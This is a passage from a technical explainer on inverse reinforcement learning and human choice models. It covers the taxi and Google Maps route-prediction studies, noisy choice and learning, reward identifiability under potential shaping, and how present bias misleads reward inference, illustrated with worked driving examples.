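The similarity s is highest for paths with identical features and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. The sum includes the path itself and becomes an integral in continuous spaces. If identical options have similarity 1 and the car has similarity 0 to each bus, the sum is 1 for the car and 2 for each bus, which gives the 50–25–25 split.

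The analyst has to choose the features that define similarity, and some of these may not affect the reward, such as the side on which a path passes an obstacle. The sum also depends on the whole path, so the weight doesn't break down into one factor per step, and the soft Bellman recursion can't compute it. Bobu and colleagues use sampled paths instead.

Researchers tested the similarity-weighted model's predictions on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. The other group, of 37 people, saw two additional paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right path. The softmax formula predicts that the left path's share falls to 23%, while the similarity-weighted model predicts no change. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly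 from the softmax prediction but not from the similarity-weighted model's.

The significance test treats 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. The true share could be 60%, which is within the margin of error. In that case, the softmax formula would have predicted 33% for the second group, which is compatible with the observed 41%. The study therefore favours similarity weighting but doesn't rule out the plain formula. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

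Similarity affects how much an observer learns from a demonstration. Suppose one path goes left and nine near-identical paths go right, and the observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to value going left by 1 more than going right, or the reverse. Under the softmax formula with β = 1, if the person goes right, the observer becomes only 56% confident that they prefer the right. If the person goes left, the observer becomes 86% confident that they prefer the left. With similarity weights, the observer is 73% confident in either case. Bobu and colleagues call the first result under-learning and the second over-learning. In their simulations, each model inferred rewards best from demonstrations it had generated, so the weights help only if people group similar paths.

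Twelve people then guided a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, inferences from a single demonstration varied less under the similarity-weighted model than under the plain softmax formula if the samples contained 100 paths or fewer. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the plain softmax formula was more consistent. They could not check which model was more accurate, because they did not know the participants' true rewards.

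## How well the model predicts human behaviour

An observer who does not know people's true rewards can test a choice model by fitting it to some of their recorded choices and predicting the rest. The 2008 paper that introduced the path model included such a test on taxi routes in Pittsburgh.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues matched the GPS readings to the road network and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these because they were too noisy, had too many loops or covered fewer than ten road segments. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and tested them on the other 7,403.

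The 22 features of each route were the miles it covered on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of times it went straight on, left, right, hard left or hard right. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights. The models predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

| | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log-probability |
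|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Q\* model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Q\* model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The 78.79% is the share of an average trip's distance that the path model's predicted route got right, not the share of trips it predicted correctly. If a prediction counts as correct when it matches at least 90% of a trip's distance, the model predicted only 53% of trips correctly.

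The margins are also small. The path model beat its closest rival by only about one percentage point of distance matched, although Ziebart and colleagues report that its improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level. At the 90% threshold, the lead was 2.2 points, or about 165 of the 7,403 trips. Most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning which roads and turns drivers avoid, regardless of the choice model used. The lowest-cost route under the Q\* model's weights achieved five sixths of the path model's gain in distance matched.

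The difference in log-probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, the path model makes a typical trip 2.9 times as probable as the Q\* model does. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted the path model within a fixed class of reasonably good paths. If they also calculated the test probabilities within that class, some of the advantage came from ruling out bad routes in advance. The paper is also inconsistent about which trips this column covers, referring to the training trips in the text and the withheld trips in the table.

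The researchers split the data by trip rather than by driver, so the same drivers on the same roads could appear in both the training and test sets. The test therefore doesn't show how well the weights would predict other drivers or another city.

### Adding context, destinations and daily activities

In their 2009 paper, Ziebart and colleagues report a version that also used the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. It matched 82.6% of distance, and 61.0% of trips at the 90% threshold. They compared it with Markov models, which use drivers' past turn frequencies to predict the next turn from the destination and the last few road segments. The best of these matched 62.5% of distance, ten points less than the fastest route did. The comparison did not include a Q\* model with the same extra information, so it is evidence that this information and a shared reward are useful, but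 not evidence for the path model's formula.

The path model can also infer where a driver is going. If she has driven from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination d) ∝ P₀(d) exp(V_d(B) − V_d(A))

where P₀(d) is the probability of d before the trip and V_d is the soft value of a place for someone heading to d. The reward for the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. Suppose the office and the airport are equally likely at first. If her soft value rises from −10 to −6 for the office and from −12 to −11 for the airport, the office becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the airport.

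In tests on real trips, this method clearly outperformed a Markov model. It did somewhat better than Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers make efficient progress, measured by travel time, but only when drivers had completed 10–30% or 90% of the trip.

In a preliminary test beyond driving, Ziebart and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey to predict one day of activities for each of 12,248 people, with activities grouped into 18 broad classes such as sleep and work. They measured error in bits, as the average of −log₂ P for a whole day. Guessing uniformly among the classes at each of the day's 288 five-minute steps gave an error of 1,200.9 bits. A Markov model, which predicts each activity from the one before it, reduced this to 122.6, since someone who is asleep will usually still be asleep five minutes later. The maximum-entropy model reached 118.3, but it also used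 age, gender and the time of day, so its small advantage may again come from better information.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) compared the same choice models in the application that Rawat and Rust call the largest published so far. It used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, on a network of 200 million states.

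Barnes and colleagues rejected the simpler method of choosing among about five candidate routes, which they attribute to the 2008 study, because the route a driver actually took is often not among the candidates. Their models instead cover all routes to the destination. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route exactly, a stricter standard than the 90% threshold for the taxis.

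Barnes and colleagues report that the share of car trips predicted exactly worldwide rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned costs to 49.6% with the learned reward, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of 24.1%. The two-wheeler figure comes from nine metropolitan areas, although the paper's abstract describes both gains as global.

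The researchers also compared choice models and reward functions in those nine areas. The simplest reward was linear in road features such as travel time, distance and surface. The most detailed one combined a neural network with a separate parameter for every road segment. The table shows the share of trips that each combination predicted exactly.

| | Cars, linear reward | Cars, detailed reward | Two-wheelers, linear reward | Two-wheelers, detailed reward |
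|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| Q\* model | 45.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Path model | 45.2% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 54.9% |
| Limited-horizon model | 45.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 55.6% |

A more detailed reward adds between four and seven points in every row, but the Q\* and path models never differ by more than 0.6 points. Barnes and colleagues also tested two intermediate reward functions, which makes eight comparisons between these two models. The Q\* model was more accurate in five of them and gave the observed trips a higher average log-probability in the same five, so the path model's advantage in Pittsburgh does not seem to be general.

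A model could also predict routes accurately but assign them poor probabilities. The path model with a separate parameter for every segment and no neural network predicted 49.2% of car trips exactly, compared with 45.4% for the neural network alone. But its average log-probability was −26.7, which is a probability of about 1 in 400 billion for a typical trip. The neural network's was −3.7, or 1 in 42. A navigation service needs only the best route, so it can use a reward even if its softmax probabilities are badly wrong.

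The trips came from people using Google Maps for navigation. Many drivers were presumably following a route it had suggested, so the data reflect Google's earlier recommendations as well as drivers' preferences.

### Planning ten road segments ahead

The limited-horizon model in the table has a parameter H, and different settings of H give the other models. When the modelled driver evaluates a turn, she uses log-sum-exp for her choices over the next H − 1 segments and assumes she will take the best route from there. With H = 1, she assumes she will take the best route immediately after the turn, as in the Q\* model. With no limit on H, she uses log-sum-exp all the way to the destination, as in the path model. Setting H to zero gives maximum margin planning.

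Accuracy was highest at a horizon of H = 10, about a tenth of an average car trip. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all paths within some distance and approximate what lies beyond. This is only a hypothesis, and the limited-horizon model describes a short-sighted driver poorly, because in the model she still finds the best route beyond the horizon without error. The paper mentions a 2015 model by MacGlashan and Littman that comes closer to short-sightedness, since it sets all rewards beyond the horizon to zero.

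A horizon of ten segments could also improve predictions because of how it treats overlapping routes, even if drivers plan their whole route in advance. The model counts two routes as separate options from the start if they separate within the horizon, and as one option if they separate later. Suppose there are three equal routes, two of which begin together. If those two separate within the horizon, the model gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. If they separate later, it gives 50% to the third route and 25% to each of the overlapping two, which is roughly the right correction for overlap.

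The advantage could also be partly computational, because the path model's training was sometimes unstable, with large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero. Barnes and colleagues prove that its loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of exponentiated rewards is below 1, and infinite if it is above 1. The requirement that each side street's penalty exceed log 2 was a special case of this condition. Models with a finite horizon don't have this problem.

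With the detailed reward, the limited-horizon model beat the next best model by only 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, so neither is significant at the usual 5% level. They note that their calculation is probably conservative, because it ignores that all the models were tested on the same trips.

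### Noisy choices and noisy learning

Researchers can rarely tell from route data whether a driver who took the worse road knew it was worse or had misjudged the roads beforehand. The softmax formula places all the randomness in the choice, not in the values the driver assigns to the roads. In a laboratory, researchers can control what people have had a chance to learn, so they can look for errors in the values themselves.

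Mistakes caused by wrong beliefs can be more likely to repeat than mistakes caused by random choice. Suppose the reward for taking one of two roads is higher by 1, and a driver chooses by the softmax formula with β = 1. She takes the worse road 27% of the time, and a mistake today doesn't make one tomorrow any more likely. Now suppose she always takes the road she believes is better, but her estimate of the difference has a normally distributed error that also leads her to the worse road 27% of the time. If her estimation errors today and tomorrow have a correlation of 0.8, a mistake today gives her a 69% chance of making another tomorrow.

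In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) fitted a model with both kinds of error to people's choices in a simple game. On each turn, participants chose one of two shapes and saw its reward. In the reference condition, each shape's average reward stayed fixed during a short round. In a second condition, the rewards varied more around fixed averages, and in a third, the averages drifted. The researchers recruited 200 adults for each of two datasets and analysed 154 and 142 after exclusions.

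In the fitted model, a participant moves her estimate of a shape's value part of the way towards each new reward, with a random error proportional to the size of the move. She then chooses using the softmax formula. This model fitted better in every condition than a model with only the learning error or only the softmax. The softmax formula therefore helps describe these choices but is incomplete on its own.

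β also varied. It was lower when the averages drifted, meaning that participants chose more randomly, but their learning became more precise. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the second dataset. Participants with a higher softmax temperature (1/β) switched between shapes much more often, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Those with noisier learning switched slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.14, as one would expect if misjudgements persist.

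Higher stakes also affect the two kinds of noise differently. If every reward in the game doubles, the learning errors double too, because they are proportional to the updates. A person whose only errors are in learning therefore makes the same choices as before. If she chose the worse option 27% of the time, she still does, whereas the softmax formula with β fixed at 1 predicts that the rate would fall to 12%.

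β from this game is not a good measure of carelessness, because participants saw only the reward of the shape they chose and so sometimes had good reason to try the one that seemed worse. Trying it is more useful when the average rewards drift, and Lee and colleagues found in simulations that the participants' adjustments were adaptive. A commuter who already knows her roads gains nothing by exploring them, so her β may behave differently.

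*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing the constant β with a function of the state, so that the amount of noise in choices can vary. This would let a model predict careful choices at a dangerous junction and careless ones on a quiet street. However, the errors remain independent once the state is known, so the model would still represent a persistent misjudgement as a series of unrelated errors.

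### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, allow a person's errors to be consistent. In the causal-entropy model, everyone with the same reward follows the same random policy, so past choices don't help to predict the next one if the reward and current state are known. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that each person has her own policy π, with probability

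P(π) ∝ p₀(π) exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and p₀ is a starting distribution over policies. Better policies are more probable, but a person who has a bad policy keeps it. As the observer watches her, he updates the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads every morning, and always taking road A instead of road B would lower her total return by 1. Let β be 1 and p₀ be the starting distribution that Laidlaw and Dragan use, which favours policies that nearly always make the same choice in the same state. An observer at first expects her to take road A with probability 33%. This rises to 79% after he sees her take it once, and to 95% after he sees her take it four mornings in a row.

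A task of realistic size has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy, so that each new list represents a different person. The training favours policies that perform well and differ from one another. A second network learns from simulated players to predict a player's next action from all their earlier ones. Neither network needs human data, but both require the reward to be known.

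One study tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the causal-entropy model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which learns by imitation and had been trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens. In one recurring situation in each layout, a player kept making the same suboptimal move. The policy distribution learned to predict that move, while the causal-entropy model continued to predict a different one.

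However, the comparison with random guessing counts less against the model than it seems to, because the players did nothing in most time steps. A three-minute game has around 1,200 steps, or nearly seven a second, so many of these pauses may be reaction time rather than decisions. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the pauses, the causal-entropy model's predictions improved, though they were still worse than those of the policy distribution. They also tested a version of their method that had no information about the reward. It appeared to rival the best models only when they included the pauses, because it had mostly learned to predict that players would stay still.

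The choice of β may also have disadvantaged the causal-entropy model. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models because lower values led to returns near zero, and did not fit it to the players. A different β might have improved the causal-entropy model's predictions, but no fixed value would let it learn from a player's repeated mistakes.

The researchers then trained artificial partners to cooperate with each kind of modelled player. Partners trained with the policy distribution performed consistently better than those trained with the causal-entropy model. But the partners were tested with a program that imitated recorded human players, not with people. Partners that could remember the other player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, although adapting to an individual was the main advantage of the policy distribution. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners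 with memory may be harder to train.

### Prediction without the right motive

Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better estimates of rewards, but they left this for future work. In *Overcooked*, behaviour cloning, which uses no reward, predicted at least as well as their method, so predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model has the right reward.

A fitted reward can predict behaviour well because its error about people's motives compensates for an error in the data. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers went through it. The model of Barnes and colleagues matched the drivers' behaviour by giving the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. Drivers had no special liking for that segment. If someone corrected the map and left the reward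 unchanged, the model would start to send drivers through the gate even when another route was better.

The fitted weights in the taxi study include a penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which Ziebart and colleagues say helps to penalise routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may dislike the crossings on such routes, but, like the link penalty in the Borlänge data, part of this penalty may only make up for the path model's neglect of overlap between routes.

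Identifying people's motives correctly matters most when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that economists cannot tell from past purchases alone what a lower tax would do. They therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate the effects of lower rates. Such a calculation can be wrong even if the model predicts purchases under the high tax perfectly.

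Testing on a random split of trips on the same roads, as in Pittsburgh, does not show whether the learned weights compensate for local conditions that the road data leave out. Barnes and colleagues came closer to testing this by using rewards learned in one region to predict trips in another. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to local differences in preferences. It would also fall if drivers everywhere had the same preferences but the weights compensated for those missing local conditions.

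## Which rewards behaviour can reveal

Suppose a driver follows the causal-entropy model exactly, and an observer knows this, her discount factor and the transition probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if he can watch her for as long as he likes, the share of times she takes each action in each state converges to her true policy, so sampling error disappears. He still cannot work out her reward, because many different rewards produce the same policy.

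### Rewards that produce the same policy

As with IQ-Learn, the observed choices fix only the differences between action values in the same state. With β = 1, for two actions a and b,

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The observer can therefore choose any number as V(s) for each state. The action values are then V(s) + log π(a | s), and solving the soft Bellman recursion for the reward gives

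r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. They also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with establishing this ambiguity in 2002.

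Any two rewards r and r̂ that produce the same policy are related by

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called a potential, assigns a number to each state. This change to the reward is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same. The same is true of Q\*, so shaping doesn't affect choices in the Q\* model either.

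### The log-policy reward

The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to log π(a | s). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call this a pseudo-reward. It fits any policy perfectly if every action has positive probability.

In the example of the bridge that sometimes closes, the driver waits at 73% of closed gates. The log-policy reward for waiting is log 0.73, or −0.31. This reward only restates how often she waits, so it can't explain why she does. Every soft value under this reward is zero, so the future doesn't affect her choices. A driver who plans the whole trip and one who never looks past the next turn can therefore have the same policy.

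### Same behaviour now, different behaviour later

In the bridge example, shaping the original rewards with a potential of −1 at the closed gate and zero elsewhere raises the rewards for waiting and for the detour by 1 each. It lowers the reward for the bridge by 0.2, because the bridge leads to a closed gate one time in five. The table compares the original and shaped rewards with the log-policy reward.

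| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | −2 | −2 | −1.08 |
| Bridge | −1 | −1.2 | −0.42 |
| Waiting at the gate | −2 | −1 | −0.31 |
| Detour from the gate | −3 | −2 | −1.31 |
| Takes bridge, closed 20% of the time | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Takes bridge, never closed | 73% | 69% | 66% |
| Takes bridge, closed 80% of the time | 41% | 56% | 66% |

No number of trips at the original closing probability can distinguish between the three columns, but their predictions differ once that probability changes. Under the log-policy reward, the driver doesn't respond to the change.

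The shaped reward fails when the closing probability changes because the old probability is built into it. An extra 0.2 on every bridge crossing has the same average effect as an extra 1 each time the gate is closed. If the observer recorded the extra 1 as a penalty for finding the gate closed, his predictions would match the original reward's at any closing probability. This form of shaping depends on the state the driver actually reaches, and Ng, Harada and Russell's result shows that it doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment. Errors can arise when the observer averages over next states and attaches the average to the action, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) illustrates.

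Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a rule estimated under one government policy may not hold under another. Inferring a reward was meant to avoid this, but a reward that merely reproduces the old decision rule may also fail when the policy changes.

### Reward scale and β

The policy doesn't reveal the scale of the reward either, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set β to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

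This convention doesn't affect predictions of one driver's choices, but it matters when comparing drivers. Suppose two drivers both wait at 73% of closed gates. For the first, waiting is better than the detour by 1 and β is 1. For the second, it is better by 10 and β is 0.1. If their detours are mistakes, always waiting would increase the first driver's reward by an average of 0.27 per closed gate and the second's by 2.7. We can't tell from their choices which driver needs more help, even if we change the roads, because β multiplies the reward in every environment.

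A toll can be used to express differences in reward in dollars. If a one-dollar toll lowers the log-odds of a driver taking the bridge by 0.5, then a difference of 1 in β times the reward is worth two dollars to that driver. But two drivers whose rewards have the same dollar values may still care about a dollar to different degrees.

### Knowing one reward in each state

An observer who uses a short list of features can remove the ambiguity without noticing. If he fixes the costs in the bridge example at 1, 2, 2 and 3 in advance, he only has to infer the weight on cost. That weight is unique, but his choice of costs has already ruled out the shaped reward.

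Economists usually make the assumption explicit by fixing the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, as GLADIUS also does. If the anchor action is a₀, the soft values must satisfy

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

This is a system of linear equations with one equation and one unknown per state, and it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. That solution determines the rewards of the other actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives Rust's bus-engine model, in which one action has a reward of zero, as the classic case.

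An observer cannot detect a wrong anchor from the data. If he correctly puts the road at −2 but wrongly puts waiting at −1, he recovers the shaped reward in the table. This reward fits the driver's present behaviour exactly, but with it he predicts that she would take the bridge 56% of the time, instead of 41%, if it were closed on four trips out of five.

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor to a known average reward in each state under some reference policy. Measured payoffs from a separate set of decisions could supply these averages. A common alternative is to assume that the rewards in each state average zero. In the bridge example, that convention gives waiting a reward of +0.5 and the detour −0.5. Reaching a closed gate then has a positive soft value, so more frequent closures would attract the driver, and her predicted share of bridge trips rises from 66% to 76%. The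 observer therefore needs real knowledge of a payoff to predict what happens after the transitions change.

### Watching the same reward in two environments

An observer who knows no payoffs can learn from a change that has already happened. Suppose he has watched the driver both when the bridge was closed on 20% of days and when it was closed on 80%. Her share of bridge trips fell from 66% to 41%, which lowered the log-odds by 1.012. If her rewards stayed the same, only the chance of reaching the gate changed, so

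(0.2 − 0.8) × V(gate) = 1.012, and therefore V(gate) ≈ −1.687

This matches the soft value calculated from the original rewards. Since she waits 73% of the time, the reward for waiting must be −1.687 + log 0.73, or −2. The bridge's reward must also be 1 higher than the road's. The only unknown left is an amount common to the road and the bridge, which every trip includes.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two environments that they call value-distinguishing. Roughly, no change to the soft values, other than adding a constant, can alter the inferred reward in the same way in both. Under this condition, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping, with identification failing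 if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

The environments can also differ in their discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two demonstrators who face the same transitions and have the same reward but discount the future differently. This is a strong requirement, because the observer has to know both discount factors and be confident that the demonstrators share a reward. The actions must also lead to different states, since discounting makes no difference to a choice that doesn't affect the future.

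With real data, the environments need to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. With 1,000 trips at each closing probability, the standard error of V(gate) is about 0.15 if the probabilities are 20% and 80%, but about 1.9 if they are 20% and 25%, which is larger than V(gate) itself.

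A third environment, where the bridge is closed half the time, can test whether the driver's rewards stayed the same. If they did, she should take the bridge on 54% of trips.

### Deadlines and the shape of the state graph

Sometimes a single environment provides enough variety to determine the rewards. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic tasks that last a known number of steps and have the same reward function at every step. In these tasks, the probabilities of any two paths from the same start reveal the difference between their total rewards. Whether these differences determine the rewards of individual actions depends on which paths exist.

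Suppose a commuter travels back and forth between home and work, with a choice of two roads in each direction. Her choices show which road she prefers each way, but not whether she dislikes the outward journey more than the return, because all plans of the same length contain the same number of outward and return journeys.

Now suppose there is only one road, but she can also spend a turn at home. She plans two turns ahead and chooses among three paths:

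| Path | Share |
|---|---|
| Stay home twice | 20% |
| Stay home, then go to work | 30% |
| Go to work, then return | 50% |

The first two paths differ only in their second step, so the reward for going to work is higher than the reward for staying home by log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. The last two paths each include one journey to work, so the reward for the return journey is higher than the reward for staying home by log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. The observer now knows all three rewards up to a constant.

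Kim and colleagues prove that, when every state–action pair can eventually lead to every other, behaviour over a long enough horizon determines the reward of every action up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic. A graph is periodic if some whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle, as 2 does for the commuter who cannot stay home, and aperiodic otherwise. An action that leaves the state unchanged makes the graph aperiodic. They therefore suggest that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze should let it stay still.

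The method relies on the deadline because the mouse has no future to consider on the last step, so its choice there reflects only immediate rewards. Earlier choices add information about what follows. This works only if the mouse knows when the task will end and plans for it. The ambiguity also returns if rewards can change from step to step, as Cao and colleagues point out.

Random transitions can make rewards impossible to infer from behaviour. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a random state, with all states equally likely. Even if one state had a reward 10 higher than the others, the demonstrator would still choose uniformly because no action would make reaching it more likely. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions if the final reward is known and each state offers enough actions with different effects.

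### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues restrict the reward by assuming that it depends on where the demonstrator is, not on what she does there. If the states are road segments, for example, the reward could be the discomfort of driving along each one. Both turns at a junction then have the same immediate reward, so a preference for one turn can only reflect the difference in value between the segments that follow.

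If a chain of such comparisons connects every segment to every other, the observer knows all the soft values up to a constant, and these determine the reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call this the decomposability condition. The commuter who only alternates between home and work fails it because she never chooses between the two. Letting her stay home also fixes this problem.

Cao and colleagues found that the condition, as stated, leaves the role of actions unclear. A task with one action in each state and random transitions can satisfy it, although watching someone with no choices reveals nothing about their rewards. They prove that the condition works if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases that meet the condition but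 don't yield a transferable reward, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

How one defines the state partly determines whether a reward depends only on the state. A reward that penalises left turns depends on the action, unless the state also records how the driver entered the road segment. If the true reward depends on actions in ways the state doesn't record, there may be no state-only reward that fits the behaviour.

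### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. In economics, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that one can identify the answer to a particular counterfactual question without identifying the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with the same transitions and discount factor, the difference in value between any two policies is the same for all equivalent rewards, because shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

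In the bridge example, always choosing the lowest-cost option has an average cost of 1.40, compared with 1.75 for choosing at random. Under the log-policy reward, the average costs are 0.48 and 0.83. The difference is 0.35 in both cases, so even a reward that explains nothing can rank policies correctly in the environment where the observer estimated it.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that predictions also stay correct if an action is removed or the agent starts to respond more strongly to value. The same is true if a known amount is added to one action's reward, because the shaping terms cancel in all three cases. A percentage change to the reward can make predictions wrong, because its size depends on the level of the reward. The table shows predictions for the bridge when it is closed 20% of the time.

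| Change | Prediction | Original reward | Shaped reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detour at the gate | Takes bridge | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| β doubles | Takes bridge | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Toll worth 1 on the bridge | Takes bridge | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Waiting becomes half as costly | Waits at gate | 88% | 82% | 76% |

An observer who knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor can therefore predict the effect of closing the detour. To predict the effect of halving the penalty for waiting, the observer also needs to know how large that penalty is.

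### Imitation, transfer and welfare

Imitation requires only the policy, so the ambiguity doesn't affect it. Skalse and Abate note that an imitation method can infer the wrong preferences and still imitate successfully. Fu and colleagues found support for this when they compared adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward, with generative adversarial imitation learning, which does not. The two methods differed negligibly in performance on standard simulated tasks with unchanged conditions.

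They then trained on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged robot, and afterwards shrank and disabled two of its legs. The imitation policy scored −59 and the robot failed to move forward. A robot trained afresh on the inferred state-only reward learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130, well below the 316 scored by one trained on the true reward.

In a smaller test with 16 states and random transitions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The version that let rewards depend on actions learned a reward close to the log-policy reward. When the transitions changed, a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random choice. But the state-only restriction can also lower performance. On a simulated running task with unchanged conditions, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version.

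Claims about welfare can require even more than predictions do. Suppose the council wants to know how much the driver would gain if the bridge never closed. All four rewards fit her present behaviour perfectly, but they give different answers. Her soft value at the start would rise by 0.23 under the original reward, rise by 0.09 under the shaped reward, and stay the same under the log-policy reward. Under the convention that rewards average zero in every state, it would fall by 0.10, which would imply that keeping the bridge open harmed her. Even with the right reward, the council would have to decide whether the entropy included in the soft value is a real benefit to her, and how to compare her gain with other drivers'.

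## Inferring rewards when people err systematically

The softmax formula treats mistakes as random. In the Q\* model, random mistakes can bring a driver's choice between two options closer to even, but they cannot make her choose the worse one more than half the time. With enough trips, an observer can still tell which option is better. But a bias pushes her choices the same way every time, so more trips make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

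### A driver who plans to resist temptation

Suppose a driver can go home from work along the main road, which passes a bakery, or along a ring road. The ring road is longer, so taking it has a reward of −0.5. Driving past the bakery without stopping has a reward of 0. Stopping has an immediate reward of 3 and a later reward of −5, because it spoils her dinner, for a total of −2.

The driver is present-biased, so she always gives later rewards half their weight. At the roundabout, the pleasure and the spoiled dinner are both still in the future, so she halves both. Stopping looks worth −1, so she plans to drive past the bakery, and she prefers the main road to the ring road by 0.5. When she reaches the bakery, she halves only the dinner. Stopping now looks worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and she tends to give in. If β is 2, she takes the main road on 73% of evenings and stops on 73% of the evenings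 when she reaches the bakery.

An observer who assumes the Q\* model with β = 2 and no present bias infers that stopping has a reward of +0.5. The main road then seems worth 0.5 to her, so he can explain why she takes it 73% of the time only by giving the ring road a reward of 0. The standard error of his estimate for stopping is 0.11 after she has passed the bakery 100 times and 0.01 after 10,000 times, but the estimate still has the wrong sign.

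A driver who foresees that she will give in and stop 73% of the time values the main road at −0.73, so at the roundabout she takes the ring road on 61% of evenings. The observer then concludes that she enjoys the longer drive.

| | True reward | Inferred if she expects to resist | Inferred if she expects to give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the bakery | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Taking the ring road | −0.5 | 0 | +0.73 |

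Every evening, a self-driving car that maximised the first inferred reward would stop at the bakery, and one that maximised the second would take the ring road. Under the true rewards, the best choice is to take the main road and drive past the bakery.

Calling −2 the true reward gives priority to what the driver wants at the roundabout over what she wants at the bakery. Most people would probably agree with that choice, since she holds the same view whenever the bakery is not in front of her, but it is a judgement about her interests that the observer cannot infer from her trips.

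### Discounting, beliefs, risk and carelessness

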